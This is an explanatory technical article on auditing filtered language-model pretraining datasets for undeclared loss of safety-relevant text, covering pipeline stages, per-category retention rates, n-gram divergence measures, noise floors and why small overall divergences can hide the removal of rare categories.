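# Auditing filtered training datasets for unreported losses of safety-relevant content

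## What is removed from training data, and what does an audit check?

Language models learn from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Before training, developers run this text through a series of programs, called filters, that remove spam, repeated pages, text in unwanted languages, poor writing and material the developers consider harmful. Filtering removes most of the text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed nearly 90% of its documents. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, kept about 1.4% of the documents they started with.

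An audit of a filtered dataset compares the text before and after filtering to establish which kinds of text the filters removed and whether the developer reported the loss. The *pool* is the collection before the filter under audit runs. The *kept set* is the documents that pass the filter and go on to training, and the *removed set* is the documents that the filter rejects. Most of the removed set is no loss to anyone. The audits described here concern *safety-relevant content*, which is text whose presence or absence changes how dangerous a model is, how well it recognises harm, or whom its safeguards serve. A *silent removal* occurs when a filter removes such content and neither the dataset's documentation nor its published statistics show it, whether or not anyone intended it.

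### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a charity publishes a page on opioid overdose, with a list of symptoms, a table of antidote doses and some reader comments. This hypothetical page goes through the real pipeline described in *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the company Meituan, built an English dataset of two trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) from twelve years of Common Crawl.

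The page arrives as HTML, and a program called an extractor strips out menus and advertisements to leave the main text. The choice of extractor affects which pages survive later filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same web pages and put each output through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard language tests, so the difference in pages could not be detected from the scores. One of the extractors, jusText, generally drops tables, and would remove the charity's dosage table even if the rest of the page got through. CuraWeb uses another, Resiliparse, which keeps tables but sometimes merges their columns.

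The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and CuraWeb keeps pages that score above 0.5. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, another large English dataset, sets the threshold at 0.65, so a page that scores 0.6, perhaps because half the comments are in Spanish, would pass this filter in CuraWeb but not in FineWeb. In Penedo and colleagues' pipeline, this early phase made one of the largest cuts. It left 48% of the original documents, and language identification accounted for most of the loss.

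CuraWeb then removes exact copies, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. If ten websites carry the charity's text word for word, one copy remains and no content is lost. The number of documents removed at this step therefore overstates how much content is lost.

The next filter is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses that trigger a document's removal. CuraWeb's covers spam and adult sites. Blocklists take little compute but are imprecise, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that they may exclude a large amount of data by accident. Penedo and colleagues, who assembled a list of 4.6 million domains, found that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. They added that word-based rules, such as the one behind the C4 dataset, can easily block medical and legal pages. Both kinds of filtering could therefore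 remove a charity's posts about drugs on a free blogging platform.

Pipelines then filter the remaining pages by form, using rules about length, repetition and the proportion of symbols to words. Many copy these rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, including a minimum of 50 words and a minimum alphabetic ratio of 0.8. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the alphabetic rule removed scientific pages full of formulas. They lowered it to 0.26, halved the minimum length, deleted five other rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from this stage. Few readers of a model's documentation see these settings, but the revised version leaves 34.2 billion documents, while the original thresholds would have left 12.7 billion.

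A quality classifier then scores the remaining documents by how closely they resemble text that the developers have chosen as good. Li, Fang and colleagues keep only the top 10%. CuraWeb's classifier, which learned from labels that GPT-4o gave to 500,000 documents, produces several scores, and this stage uses four of them: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. A document that falls below the threshold on any one of the four is removed, which cuts the dataset from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

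The safety score depends on a text's subject. The rubric assigns 0 to content involving drugs, gambling, pornography, violence and similar matters, and 1 where the main content is unrelated to them, even if a few unsafe phrases appear. It has no exception for text that discusses drugs in order to keep people alive, so a charity's page of this kind would score 0 under a literal reading. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that most rejections at this stage came from garbled or fragmentary text, but they do not count the documents that failed on safety alone, so outsiders can't tell how many such pages were removed. They also give two figures for the total cut, 31.9% and 24.8%, and the document counts support the higher one.

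If the page gets through, it goes through two more rounds of deduplication, one for near-copies and one for pages with the same meaning. The filter makes mistakes here too. Among pairs of pages that it rates as almost identical, 28% of those it treats as duplicates are not duplicates, even after the developers improved the method.

| CuraWeb stage | Documents left (billions) | Share kept from the stage before |
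|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 | |
| Exact deduplication | 41.4 | 22% |
| Web address blocklist | 39.1 | 94% |
| Rules on form | 34.2 | 87% |
| Four-score classifier | 23.2 | 68% |
| Near-copy deduplication | 7.97 | 34% |
| Deduplication by meaning | 6.42 | 81% |

*Dripper* (2025) describes a simpler pipeline. It uses a classifier to identify the language but fixed rules to assess quality, and its only safety step is filtering with blocklists of addresses and keywords.

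### Retention rates and three kinds of content

The right-hand column of the table gives retention rates for all documents together, but an audit needs a separate rate for each category. A category is any defined kind of document, such as documents in one dialect or about one field of hazardous knowledge. Its retention rate is the number of its documents in the kept set divided by the number in the pool. At CuraWeb's classifier stage, the overall rate is 68%, but the rate for overdose advice could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

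Small differences in retention compound across filtering stages. If each of five stages keeps 80% of a category's documents and 95% of all others, 33% of the category and 77% of the rest remain at the end, though no single stage looks alarming. The choice of pool matters for the same reason. An auditor who examines only the classifier stage starts from 34.2 billion documents and will miss any losses from the extractor or the language threshold.

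CuraWeb is unusually well documented, but one of its summary statistics is more reassuring than it should be. Li, Zhou and colleagues sort documents into 26 subject domains and track the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly documents are spread across the domains. Entropy barely changes at the classifier stage, from 4.419 to 4.428 bits, and they take this as assurance that their thresholds did not suppress any domain. Yet they also report that adult content, online communities, games and reference works lost documents at well above the average rate. Entropy can stay the same when one domain shrinks and another grows to match. None of the 26 domains corresponds to a dialect, so the figure would not show the loss of one.

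A low retention rate can be good or bad, depending on the content. Developers want to remove technical knowledge that would help someone do serious damage, so low retention of that knowledge is the goal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out knowledge relevant to biological threats, notes that several leading developers have publicly mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. An auditor checking this kind of filtering looks for hazardous material that the filter missed and harmless science that it removed along with the rest.

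Other text helps a model recognise harm or refuse to assist with it, such as the charity's list of symptoms or an essay that quotes abuse to explain what makes it abusive. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity. One way around this problem, used in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), is to rewrite harmful documents so that they explain the harm, which keeps historical and scientific information in the dataset.

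Filtering can also remove text in languages and dialects whose speakers a model's safeguards already serve poorly. The maintainers of FineWeb decided against classifiers that judge quality by similarity to a reference source such as Wikipedia, because they disproportionately remove text in particular dialects. They also avoided toxicity classifiers, which too often flag text about particular social identities. A model trained on little text in a dialect may well miss a threat or a plea for help written in it. This is an inference, since Hugging Face documents the removal but not its effect on safeguards. Ordinary benchmarks would not settle the question either. Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their suite of 53 tasks leaves out fairness, multilinguality and safety, so a dataset could in principle rank first on it after losing every document in these languages and dialects.

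These kinds of content overlap. For example, a developer who removes descriptions of what a nerve agent does to the body, in order to filter out hazardous knowledge, also removes information that is useful for first aid.

### Declared and undeclared change

Filters are meant to change the mix of text, so an audit checks whether the difference between the pool and the kept set matches what the developer declared. Statistics on short word sequences (n-grams) can show how large the change is, but not whether the developer declared it. For instance, CuraWeb's last step favours informative subjects. Health becomes the largest domain, at 9.11% of the dataset, while shopping and real estate shrink. The developers state this aim, so an auditor who finds the shift has only confirmed the documentation. An undeclared loss of overdose advice within the growing health domain would be a discrepancy.

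This test works only if the declaration is precise enough to be proved wrong, and many are not. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight types of harm filter, from toxicity classifiers to human review. The more recent reports tended to describe their filtering only in generic terms, and the survey found no mention of a harm filter for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The report on Google's Gemma says that heuristics and classifiers remove "harmful or low-quality content", a phrase that could describe almost any set of removed data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific, listing sexual content and personal data among the things its developers filtered. FineWeb's documentation is detailed enough for an auditor to test. It gives the thresholds, names the rule sets, links to the code and warns that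 program code is probably scarce in the resulting dataset.

When an audit finds an undeclared loss, auditors should try to establish the cause, because different causes need different remedies. Many losses are side effects of a rule that works as designed but also removes other text, as when the alphabetic rule discarded formulas. These side effects recur in every pipeline that copies the rule.

Some losses are errors. In May 2024 the FineWeb maintainers reissued eleven crawls after finding a fault in their deduplication. In *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*, a user, kimcando, asked why the corrected files had grown. The maintainers replied that a mapping between files had broken, so the program had removed the correct number of documents from each crawl, but not the duplicates it had identified. Checking document totals would not have revealed the error.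 In January 2025 the maintainers restored about 400 billion tokens from documents in nine other crawls that the pipeline had never processed. That is roughly a quarter of the text those crawls now hold, based on the dataset card's current token counts.

The remaining possible cause is deliberate removal. The same January update removed certain web domains after a cease-and-desist notice, but the changelog does not name them, so the removal was only partly disclosed. Any of these causes could leave a category with a 5% retention rate. To identify the cause, an auditor needs code, logs or an answer from the people responsible.

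What an audit can check also depends on which data the auditor can access. An auditor who has both the original pool and the removed documents can count directly what was kept. This is possible for the 200 billion documents that Li, Fang and colleagues published as a common starting point for filtering experiments, and for C4, whose makers released both filtered and unfiltered versions.

More often only the kept set is public, and sometimes only part of it. Penedo and colleagues released 600 billion of the about 5,000 billion tokens they kept. If a rare category is missing from that extract, it may be in the unreleased 88%, the filters may have removed it, or Common Crawl may never have included it.

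The developers of many models release none of the training data. Li, Fang and colleagues note that anyone can download the weights of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but their training sets are closed and only coarsely described. An auditor can then do little more than question the model, and the answers are ambiguous. For example, Beam's developers filtered the training data and later trained the model to follow safety principles. If such a model doesn't answer questions about a subject, its training data may have lacked that subject, or the safety training may have taught it to refuse.

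## How do n-gram statistics measure the change a filter makes?

An auditor who has both the pool and the kept set can compare their n-gram counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or characters. A single word is a unigram, and two neighbouring words are a bigram. Dividing each n-gram's count by the total gives its relative frequency. The relative frequencies together form a probability distribution, written P for the pool and Q for the kept set. A divergence measures the difference between P and Q as a single number, which is zero if the filter left every frequency unchanged and grows as the frequencies differ more. The calculation needs no trained model, so it takes little enough compute to run on a whole web corpus.

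### From documents to counts

The auditor first has to normalise the text by deciding which strings count as the same word. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared word frequencies in training corpora with those in benchmarks. They converted the text to a standard Unicode form, stripped punctuation and split at spaces, but kept capital letters because names carry information. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) lowercased everything, which merges "AIDS" with "aids". Such choices affect the results. When Kim and colleagues lowercased two corpora, each corpus's measured distance from the benchmarks fell by about 0.32 bits, while the gap between the two corpora hardly changed.

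Absolute divergence values are comparable only under identical normalisation, and the auditor must process the pool and the kept set in the same way, including during text extraction. If only one of them went through an extractor that drops tables, the divergence would reflect the difference in extraction as well as the filter.

Splitting text at spaces does not work for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, and Kim and colleagues leave such scripts to future work. One alternative is to count sequences of characters. Another is to count a language model's tokens, but Kim and colleagues avoid this because two token distributions can differ merely in where the tokenizer splits words.

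Counting n-grams is simple, but the lists get very long. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (Santamaría and Axelrod, 2019) reports more than 1.1 million distinct German words in a pool of 17.6 million sentence pairs. Bigrams are far more numerous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs.

Xie and colleagues deal with this by hashing. A hash function assigns every unigram and bigram to one of 10,000 buckets, and the program counts the occurrences in each bucket. The phrase "naloxone reverses overdose" contains three unigrams and two bigrams, so it adds five counts. The same n-gram always goes to the same bucket, but unrelated n-grams have to share buckets. If "naloxone" and "voucher" share a bucket and one loses as many occurrences as the other gains, the bucket's count stays the same. Merging n-grams can lower a divergence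 but never raise it, so hashing can make a filter's effect look smaller than it was.

Santamaría and Axelrod instead shortened the list by meaning, grouping words that tend to have the same neighbours into 1,000 clusters. They labelled each word with its cluster and how much more common it was in their target text than in the pool, which reduced the German pool's vocabulary to 2,570 labels. For another method, they replaced every word that did not occur in the target text with a single label, "useless", which covered 1,050,590 German words. An auditor who used that rule with the kept set as the target could not tell which words the filter had eliminated, because they would all have the same label.

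### Five measures on four words

Suppose a language has only four words. The pool contains 10,000 words, counting repeats, and the filter keeps 4,000 of them. Naloxone is a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

| Word | Count in pool | P | Count in kept set | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| price | 3,000 | 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| health | 1,900 | 0.19 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
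| naloxone | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the usual formulas and their values for this example. The sums run over all words w, and M is the average of the two distributions, ½(P + Q). Natural logarithms give results in nats, and base-2 logarithms give bits. One bit is 0.693 nats.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | Σ Q(w) ln[Q(w)/P(w)] | 0.023 nats |
| KL(P‖Q) | Σ P(w) ln[P(w)/Q(w)] | infinite |
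| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | 0.0067 nats |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs[Q(w) − P(w)] | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy H(Q, P) | −Σ Q(w) ln P(w) | 1.063 nats |

KL(Q‖P) is an average over the kept text. "The" contributes nothing because its frequency did not change. "Price" contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.30), or −0.046, and "health" contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.19), or 0.069. "Naloxone" has zero weight in the kept text, so it drops out of the sum. KL(P‖Q) is an average over the pool, where "naloxone" still has a weight of 0.01, and its term divides by zero.

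The direction of KL divergence matters more in filtering than in most of its other uses. A filter that only deletes documents cannot introduce new words, so every word in the kept set also occurs in the pool and KL(Q‖P) is always finite. If the filter keeps a share s of the running words, no word's relative frequency can rise by more than a factor of 1/s, so KL(Q‖P) cannot exceed ln(1/s). For a classifier that keeps a tenth of the text, the maximum is 2.30 nats, whatever it removes. KL(P‖Q) has no upper bound and becomes infinite as soon as one word disappears. The two directions also differ when no word has disappeared, and when the texts have nothing to do with filtering. Kim and colleagues measured 1.51 bits in one direction and 1.01 bits in the other between two groups of benchmarks.

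To get a finite value for KL(P‖Q), the auditor has to smooth the counts by replacing zeros with small values. Kim and colleagues give each unseen word a count of one and leave the other counts alone. In the unigram version of their method, Xie and colleagues mix in a uniform distribution with a weight of 0.00001. In the four-word example, the first rule gives a KL(P‖Q) of 0.040 nats and the second gives 0.085. The text and the filter are the same in both cases, so a published value of KL(P‖Q) means little without the smoothing rule. A word the filter removes entirely contributes P(w) × ln[P(w)/ε], where ε is the small probability it receives after smoothing, so each further tenfold cut in ε adds 0.023 nats here.

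Smoothing has little effect when the corpus contains nearly all the words in the benchmark text. In the two corpora Kim and colleagues checked, words found in the corpus made up more than 99.95% of the benchmark text, and changing or omitting the smoothing shifted their results by less than 0.003 bits. An audit is likely to be harder because a filter may remove nearly all the text on a subject, along with its vocabulary.

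If the auditor works from a sample of the pool, even KL(Q‖P) can become infinite, because a word in the kept set may be missing from that sample. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that putting observed frequencies into the formula gives an estimate with infinite bias, and proposes an "augmented" estimate to avoid this.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the difficulty because the midpoint M is zero only where both distributions are zero. It needs no smoothing constant, is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (0.693 nats). These properties make it the safest single figure to publish, although rare words affect it little. Total variation distance is easier to explain. The value of 0.06 means that 6% of the kept words would have to change to restore the pool's frequencies.

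Cross-entropy is the sum of KL(Q‖P) and the entropy of Q, which here are 0.023 and 1.040 nats. Because it includes the entropy of Q, it does not fall to zero when P and Q are identical. It is mainly useful for comparing several corpora against one fixed text, because the text's entropy is then the same in every comparison.

### Single words or longer sequences

The sentences "the dose is safe, not lethal" and "the dose is lethal, not safe" contain the same unigrams. Bigrams distinguish them, because only the first contains "is safe". Longer sequences would capture more of the meaning, but they are sparse. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Most never occur, and many of the rest occur only once, so two random halves of the same corpus would each contain many sequences that the other lacks. A comparison based on these sequences would depend heavily on the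 smoothing.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the extra context outweighs this drawback. They ranked three corpora by their cross-entropy against each of nine benchmarks and compared the rankings with the scores of models trained on those corpora. The unigram rankings matched the order of the model scores on all nine benchmarks, and the bigram rankings matched on seven. They then used three-word sequences to select training documents that resembled a group of benchmarks. The selected text was further from the benchmarks' vocabulary than text selected with unigrams. Stronger smoothing towards single-word frequencies narrowed the gap, but three-word selection still achieved at most about three quarters of the unigram improvement. A model trained on one of the three-word selections nevertheless scored 62.39% on the target tasks, the same as the model trained on the unigram selection. Xie and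 colleagues found that bigrams raised their average score slightly, from 83.50 to 83.76.

These experiments concern benchmark scores, which may not reflect everything an auditor cares about. Kim and colleagues also tried a grammar benchmark, on which models must prefer a correct sentence to a faulty one. The model trained on the corpus with the vocabulary closest to the benchmark's scored worst, at 61.0%, and the model trained on the most distant corpus scored best, at 80.9%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that n-grams capture only "a superficial word-level overlap". A filter that dropped first-aid pages but kept crime fiction with much the same vocabulary might barely change the unigram frequencies.

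A reasonable compromise is to compute the divergence twice, once with unigrams and once with hashed bigrams. If the bigram divergence is much higher than the unigram divergence, relative to what random sampling would give for each, the filter has changed how words combine as well as how often they occur.

### Closeness to a target and closeness to the pool

These methods come from research on data selection, which has a different aim from an audit. A developer building a model for a purpose such as translating lectures has a little suitable text and a huge pool of general text, and wants to find documents in the pool that resemble the suitable text. The standard method, by Moore and Lewis, trains one language model on the target text and another on the pool, then keeps the sentences that are more predictable under the first model relative to the second. Santamaría and Axelrod compared this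 method with "cynical" selection, which builds a training set by repeatedly adding the sentences that most improve a unigram model of the target. Cynical selection covered nearly all of the target's vocabulary with 84% less data.

Xie and colleagues extended this work to web-scale collections with Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR). They took n-gram hashing from fastText, a text classifier that developers already used to pick out web pages resembling Wikipedia and books. DSIR hashes n-grams into 10,000 buckets and estimates each bucket's frequency in the target and in the pool. It then weights each document by its probability under the target's frequencies divided by its probability under the pool's, and draws documents at random in proportion to their weights.

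The random draw keeps the selection varied. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the pool consists of coin flips that are 90% heads, and the target is a fair coin. Tails have the higher weight, so taking the ten highest-weighted flips gives ten tails, while a weighted draw from a large enough pool gives about half heads and half tails. DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

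To check that the buckets preserve what matters, Xie and colleagues defined a measure called KL reduction. If T is the target's distribution, P the pool's and Q that of the selected text, then

KL reduction = KL(T‖P) − KL(T‖Q),

averaged over several targets. It is positive when the selected text is closer to the targets than the pool was. They applied eight selection methods, gave the language model RoBERTa further training on each selection, and tested it on eight datasets. KL reduction correlated with the average score at r = 0.82. That is a strong correlation, but it rests on eight methods whose average scores differed by only 1.2 points, from 82.6 to 83.8.

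Kim and colleagues studied a similar quantity, unigram cross-entropy. They use P for the training corpus and Q for the benchmark. If Q instead stands for the training corpus, as in the formulas above, and B for the benchmark, their measure is

UCE = −Σ B(w) log Q(w) = H(B) + KL(B‖Q),

where H(B) is the benchmark's own entropy. A lower value means that the corpus more often uses the words that are common in the benchmark. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text from four corpora, with the same training recipe throughout, and tested them on ten benchmarks. The corpora with lower cross-entropy against a benchmark generally produced the models that did better on it.

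Corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also compared different selections from a single corpus. They took DCLM, the DataComp-LM project's dataset, and ranked its documents by how much each raised or lowered the cross-entropy against seven question-answering and common-sense tasks. They kept the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the ranking, or the whole corpus, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each version. They averaged the results over repeated training runs.

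| Share of documents kept | UCE against target tasks (bits) | Accuracy on seven target tasks | Accuracy on four other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 | 58.85% | 46.57% |
| 80% | 10.929 | 60.97% | 45.96% |
| 60% | 10.871 | 61.86% | 47.31% |
| 40% | 10.836 | 62.17% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 10.801 | 62.49% | 46.22% |

Accuracy on the target tasks rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction (r = −0.997), though this is based on only five points, all from one ranking of one corpus. On FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, the slope was about 8 points per bit. Accuracy on the other four tasks showed no such trend in either corpus.

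In the same study, Kim and colleagues found that removing text at random hardly changes the measure. They drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three corpora. Against HellaSwag, a benchmark on which models choose the most likely continuation of a short scene, the five subsets of C4 ranged from 11.034 to 11.039 bits. The subsets of FineWeb-Edu were all close to 11.2. This word-frequency measure therefore depends on which documents a filter removes and very little on how many. This is useful for an audit because the amount of text removed is already known.

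KL reduction and unigram cross-entropy both measure how close the filtered text is to a chosen target, whereas an audit measures how close it is to the pool the filter started with. The two can move in opposite directions, as in the DCLM experiment, where stricter selection brought the text closer to the seven tasks by making it less like the original corpus. A high correlation between cross-entropy and accuracy is evidence that word frequencies affect a model's accuracy, but it does not show that a filter that scores well on such a measure has removed nothing of value.

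Kim and colleagues' results for BETR, another selection method, illustrate the risk. BETR ranks documents by how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are to those of benchmark questions. Targeting the same seven tasks moved the selected text 0.07 to 0.09 bits closer to them in vocabulary, but 0.3 to 0.4 bits further from the four other tasks. On one of those four, LAMBADA, which requires models to predict the last word of a passage, models trained on BETR's selections scored 10 to 19 points lower in accuracy than models trained on random selections. A developer who published only the figures for the target tasks would have reported an improvement.

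A set of documents can also match a target's n-grams and still differ from the pool in ways that comparing n-gram frequencies alone would not show, such as containing shorter documents. DSIR adds up a score for every n-gram in a document, and Kim and colleagues point out that these scores are negative on average, so long documents tend to score low. They had to select about 300 million documents from DCLM to gather at least 70 billion tokens.

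### The noise floor

Word frequencies vary between random samples of the same text, so the divergence between the pool and the kept set is above zero even when a filter removes documents purely at random. An auditor needs to know this minimum, called the noise floor, before treating a small divergence as a sign of selection.

Its approximate size is easy to derive. Suppose the kept set consists of N tokens drawn independently from the pool's distribution and sorted into K buckets. Bucket k has a frequency of pₖ in the pool and qₖ in the kept set. On average qₖ equals pₖ, and its variance is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N. Let dₖ be the relative error, so that qₖ = pₖ(1 + dₖ). Then

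KL(Q‖P) = Σ pₖ(1 + dₖ) ln(1 + dₖ) ≈ Σ pₖ(dₖ + ½dₖ²).

The terms pₖdₖ add up to zero, because both sets of frequencies sum to one. This leaves ½ Σ pₖdₖ², which is the same as ½ Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ. Replacing each squared error with its average, the variance above, gives

½ Σ (1 − pₖ)/N = (K − 1)/(2N).

For 10,000 buckets and a million tokens, the floor is 9,999 divided by two million, or about 0.005 nats. In the four-word example, it is 3 divided by 8,000, or 0.0004 nats. The measured divergence of 0.023 is about 60 times that floor.

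The same expression appears in entropy estimation. A sample's entropy is on average about (K − 1)/(2N) nats lower than its source's, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) traces the discovery of this bias to early work by Miller, Basharin and Harris, and gives the remaining error as of order 1/N². The KL divergence and entropy results agree because the cross-entropy of a sample against its source is, on average, exactly the entropy of the source. The average KL divergence therefore equals the average amount by which the sample's entropy falls short.

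The formula is a rule of thumb. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) rejects a version of it as too crude because it depends on the number of occupied buckets and ignores how evenly they are filled. The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the pool's frequencies exactly. If the frequencies come from a second sample of the same size, the floor for KL divergence doubles to about 0.01 nats. The floor for Jensen-Shannon divergence between two such samples is (K − 1)/(4N), or 0.0025 nats. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) also derives the bias of Jensen-Shannon divergence from vocabulary size and sample size.

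Without hashing, the floor is higher and falls more slowly. As Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) explain in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, a great many words are very rare, so a larger sample keeps turning up new ones and K grows with N. If the frequency of the r-th most common word falls as r^(−γ), the floor for Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks as N^(−1 + 1/γ). With γ = 1.77, their value for English, ten times as much text cuts the floor by a factor of 2.7 instead of ten.

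Sampling alone can produce a large divergence in practice. Gerlach and colleagues drew two samples of about 100,000 words from the same English word distribution and found a divergence of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distribution without the long tail of rare words gave about 0.001. Even with around a billion words of printed English for each year, sampling accounted for about 10% of the divergence between years. More sophisticated entropy estimators reduced this error, but on real word frequencies it still shrank just as slowly with sample size.

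Hashing avoids this by fixing K at 10,000, so that the floor eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, but it makes rare words share buckets. Gerlach and colleagues instead suggest a generalised divergence that gives more weight to common words. That suits research on how a language changes over time, but it is a poor choice for an auditor looking for the loss of something rare.

All of these formulas assume that tokens are independent draws, which is not true of filtered text. A filter keeps or removes whole documents, and words cluster within documents. Suppose that "naloxone" appears 20 times on every page that mentions it. If a random removal takes one more of these pages than expected, the word's count drops by an extra 20. The variance of the count is then about 20 times what independent draws would give, and so is the word's contribution to the noise floor. An auditor who relied on these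 formulas could mistake chance for selective removal.

The auditor can measure the floor directly by drawing many random subsets of whole documents from the pool, each with as many tokens as the kept set. The auditor then calculates each subset's divergence from the pool. If the real filter's divergence is well above the whole range of these values, chance is not a plausible explanation. The subsets must consist of whole documents because drawing individual words would again assume that words occur independently. This method also accounts for the overlap between the kept set and the pool, which lowers the floor when the filter keeps a large share of the pool.

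Gerlach and colleagues describe a similar test that combines two texts and draws both samples from the mixture. Kim and colleagues split each corpus in half and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the halves. This floor was 0.0002 to 0.0003 bits for samples of 8.5 billion tokens and 0.0015 bits for a sample of 1.27 billion. Divergences between different corpora ranged from 0.023 to 0.056 bits, so even the smallest was about 15 times the highest floor.

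For an entire corpus, the floor is so low that the divergence caused by almost any real filter will exceed it. The floor matters more when an auditor has only a sample or wants to examine one small category. With 100,000 tokens of text in a single dialect and 10,000 buckets, the floor is 0.05 nats before clustering raises it. That is more than twice the divergence in the four-word example.

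## Why can a small overall divergence hide the loss of a rare category?

In the four-word example, the filter removed every occurrence of "naloxone", yet KL(Q‖P) was only 0.023 nats, and more than half of that came from the changes in "price" and "health". Deleting only "naloxone" would have produced a divergence of 0.010 nats, and deleting only a word a thousand times rarer would have produced 0.00001 nats. A loss raises KL(Q‖P), Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance roughly in proportion to the amount of text removed, and sometimes by less, regardless of how much that text matters for safety.

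### Removing one category and nothing else

Suppose a category makes up a share e of the pool's documents. Let C be the distribution of documents within the category and R the distribution of all the others. The pool is then a mixture of the two:

P = (1 − e)R + eC.

If a filter removes the whole category and nothing else, then Q = R. For now, we treat each document as a single item, so C and R have no items in common.

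Removing a category with probability e changes the distribution by a total variation distance of e. The category's documents lose a combined probability of e, and the remaining documents gain the same amount, because their total rises from 1 − e to 1. The absolute differences add up to 2e, and total variation distance is half that sum. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) states the general rule that restricting a distribution to some of its outcomes moves it, in total variation distance, by exactly the probability of the outcomes left out.

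For KL(Q‖P), only the kept documents count. Each has a probability 1/(1 − e) times what it was in the pool, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and the average is

KL(Q‖P) = −ln(1 − e),

which is very close to e when e is small. The same reasoning appears in research on image generators. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that produces white noise 99% of the time and good images 1% of the time. Its log-likelihood, a standard score for such models, is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of the good model alone, while scores for different models can differ by thousands. A component with weight w in a mixture costs at most ln(1/w). In filtering, the component that survives has a weight of 1 − e, so the cost is close to zero.

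Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M, which gives the remaining documents a total probability of 1 − e/2 and the removed category e/2. The result is

JS = ½[(1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − e/2)) + e ln 2] + ½ ln(1/(1 − e/2)).

For small e, the first logarithmic term is about −e/2 and the last is about +e/2. They cancel, leaving ½ e ln 2, or about 0.35e.

KL(P‖Q) is infinite without smoothing. If smoothing gives the missing category a total probability of δ, the value is

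KL(P‖Q) = (1 − e) ln[(1 − e)/(1 − δ)] + e ln(e/δ).

The next table gives the results for three sizes of category, with two choices of δ. All the divergences are in nats.

| Category's share of the pool | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) | Jensen-Shannon | KL(P‖Q), δ = 10⁻⁶ | KL(P‖Q), δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0035 | 0.082 | 0.151 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.00035 | 0.0059 | 0.0128 |
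| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000035 | 0.000014 | 0.000082 |

The smoothed KL(P‖Q) is higher than the other measures, but it still shrinks as the category gets rarer, and in the bottom row the choice of δ changes it by a factor of about six. If an auditor left the counts unsmoothed and treated an infinite value as an alarm, the alarm would almost always go off on web data. A pool of billions of pages contains vast numbers of misspellings, serial numbers and usernames that occur only once, and nearly any filter removes some of them.

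The surviving documents also show no sign of the loss, because their proportions relative to one another stay the same. If the pool has 100 recipes for every page on tax law, and the filter removes neither, the kept set has the same ratio. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves this property for a related problem, in which a program discards any output of a language model that breaks a given rule. It also proves that, of all the distributions that never break the rule, the one produced by this rejection has the lowest KL divergence from the original. For an audit, this means that deleting only the documents in a category gives a lower document-level divergence than any other way of losing the whole category.

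### Document counts and the ceiling on divergence

The same argument applies to filters that remove many kinds of document at once. If a filter keeps a fraction s of the pool's documents, each kept document's probability rises from P(d) to P(d)/s. Then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(d) ln[Q(d)/P(d)] = Σ Q(d) ln(1/s) = ln(1/s).

The document-level divergence depends only on the share of documents kept, not on which ones are removed. A filter that keeps 90% of the pool gives a divergence of 0.105 nats whether it removes a random tenth or every page about medicine. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* states the same result as minus the logarithm of the share of outputs that the program accepts.

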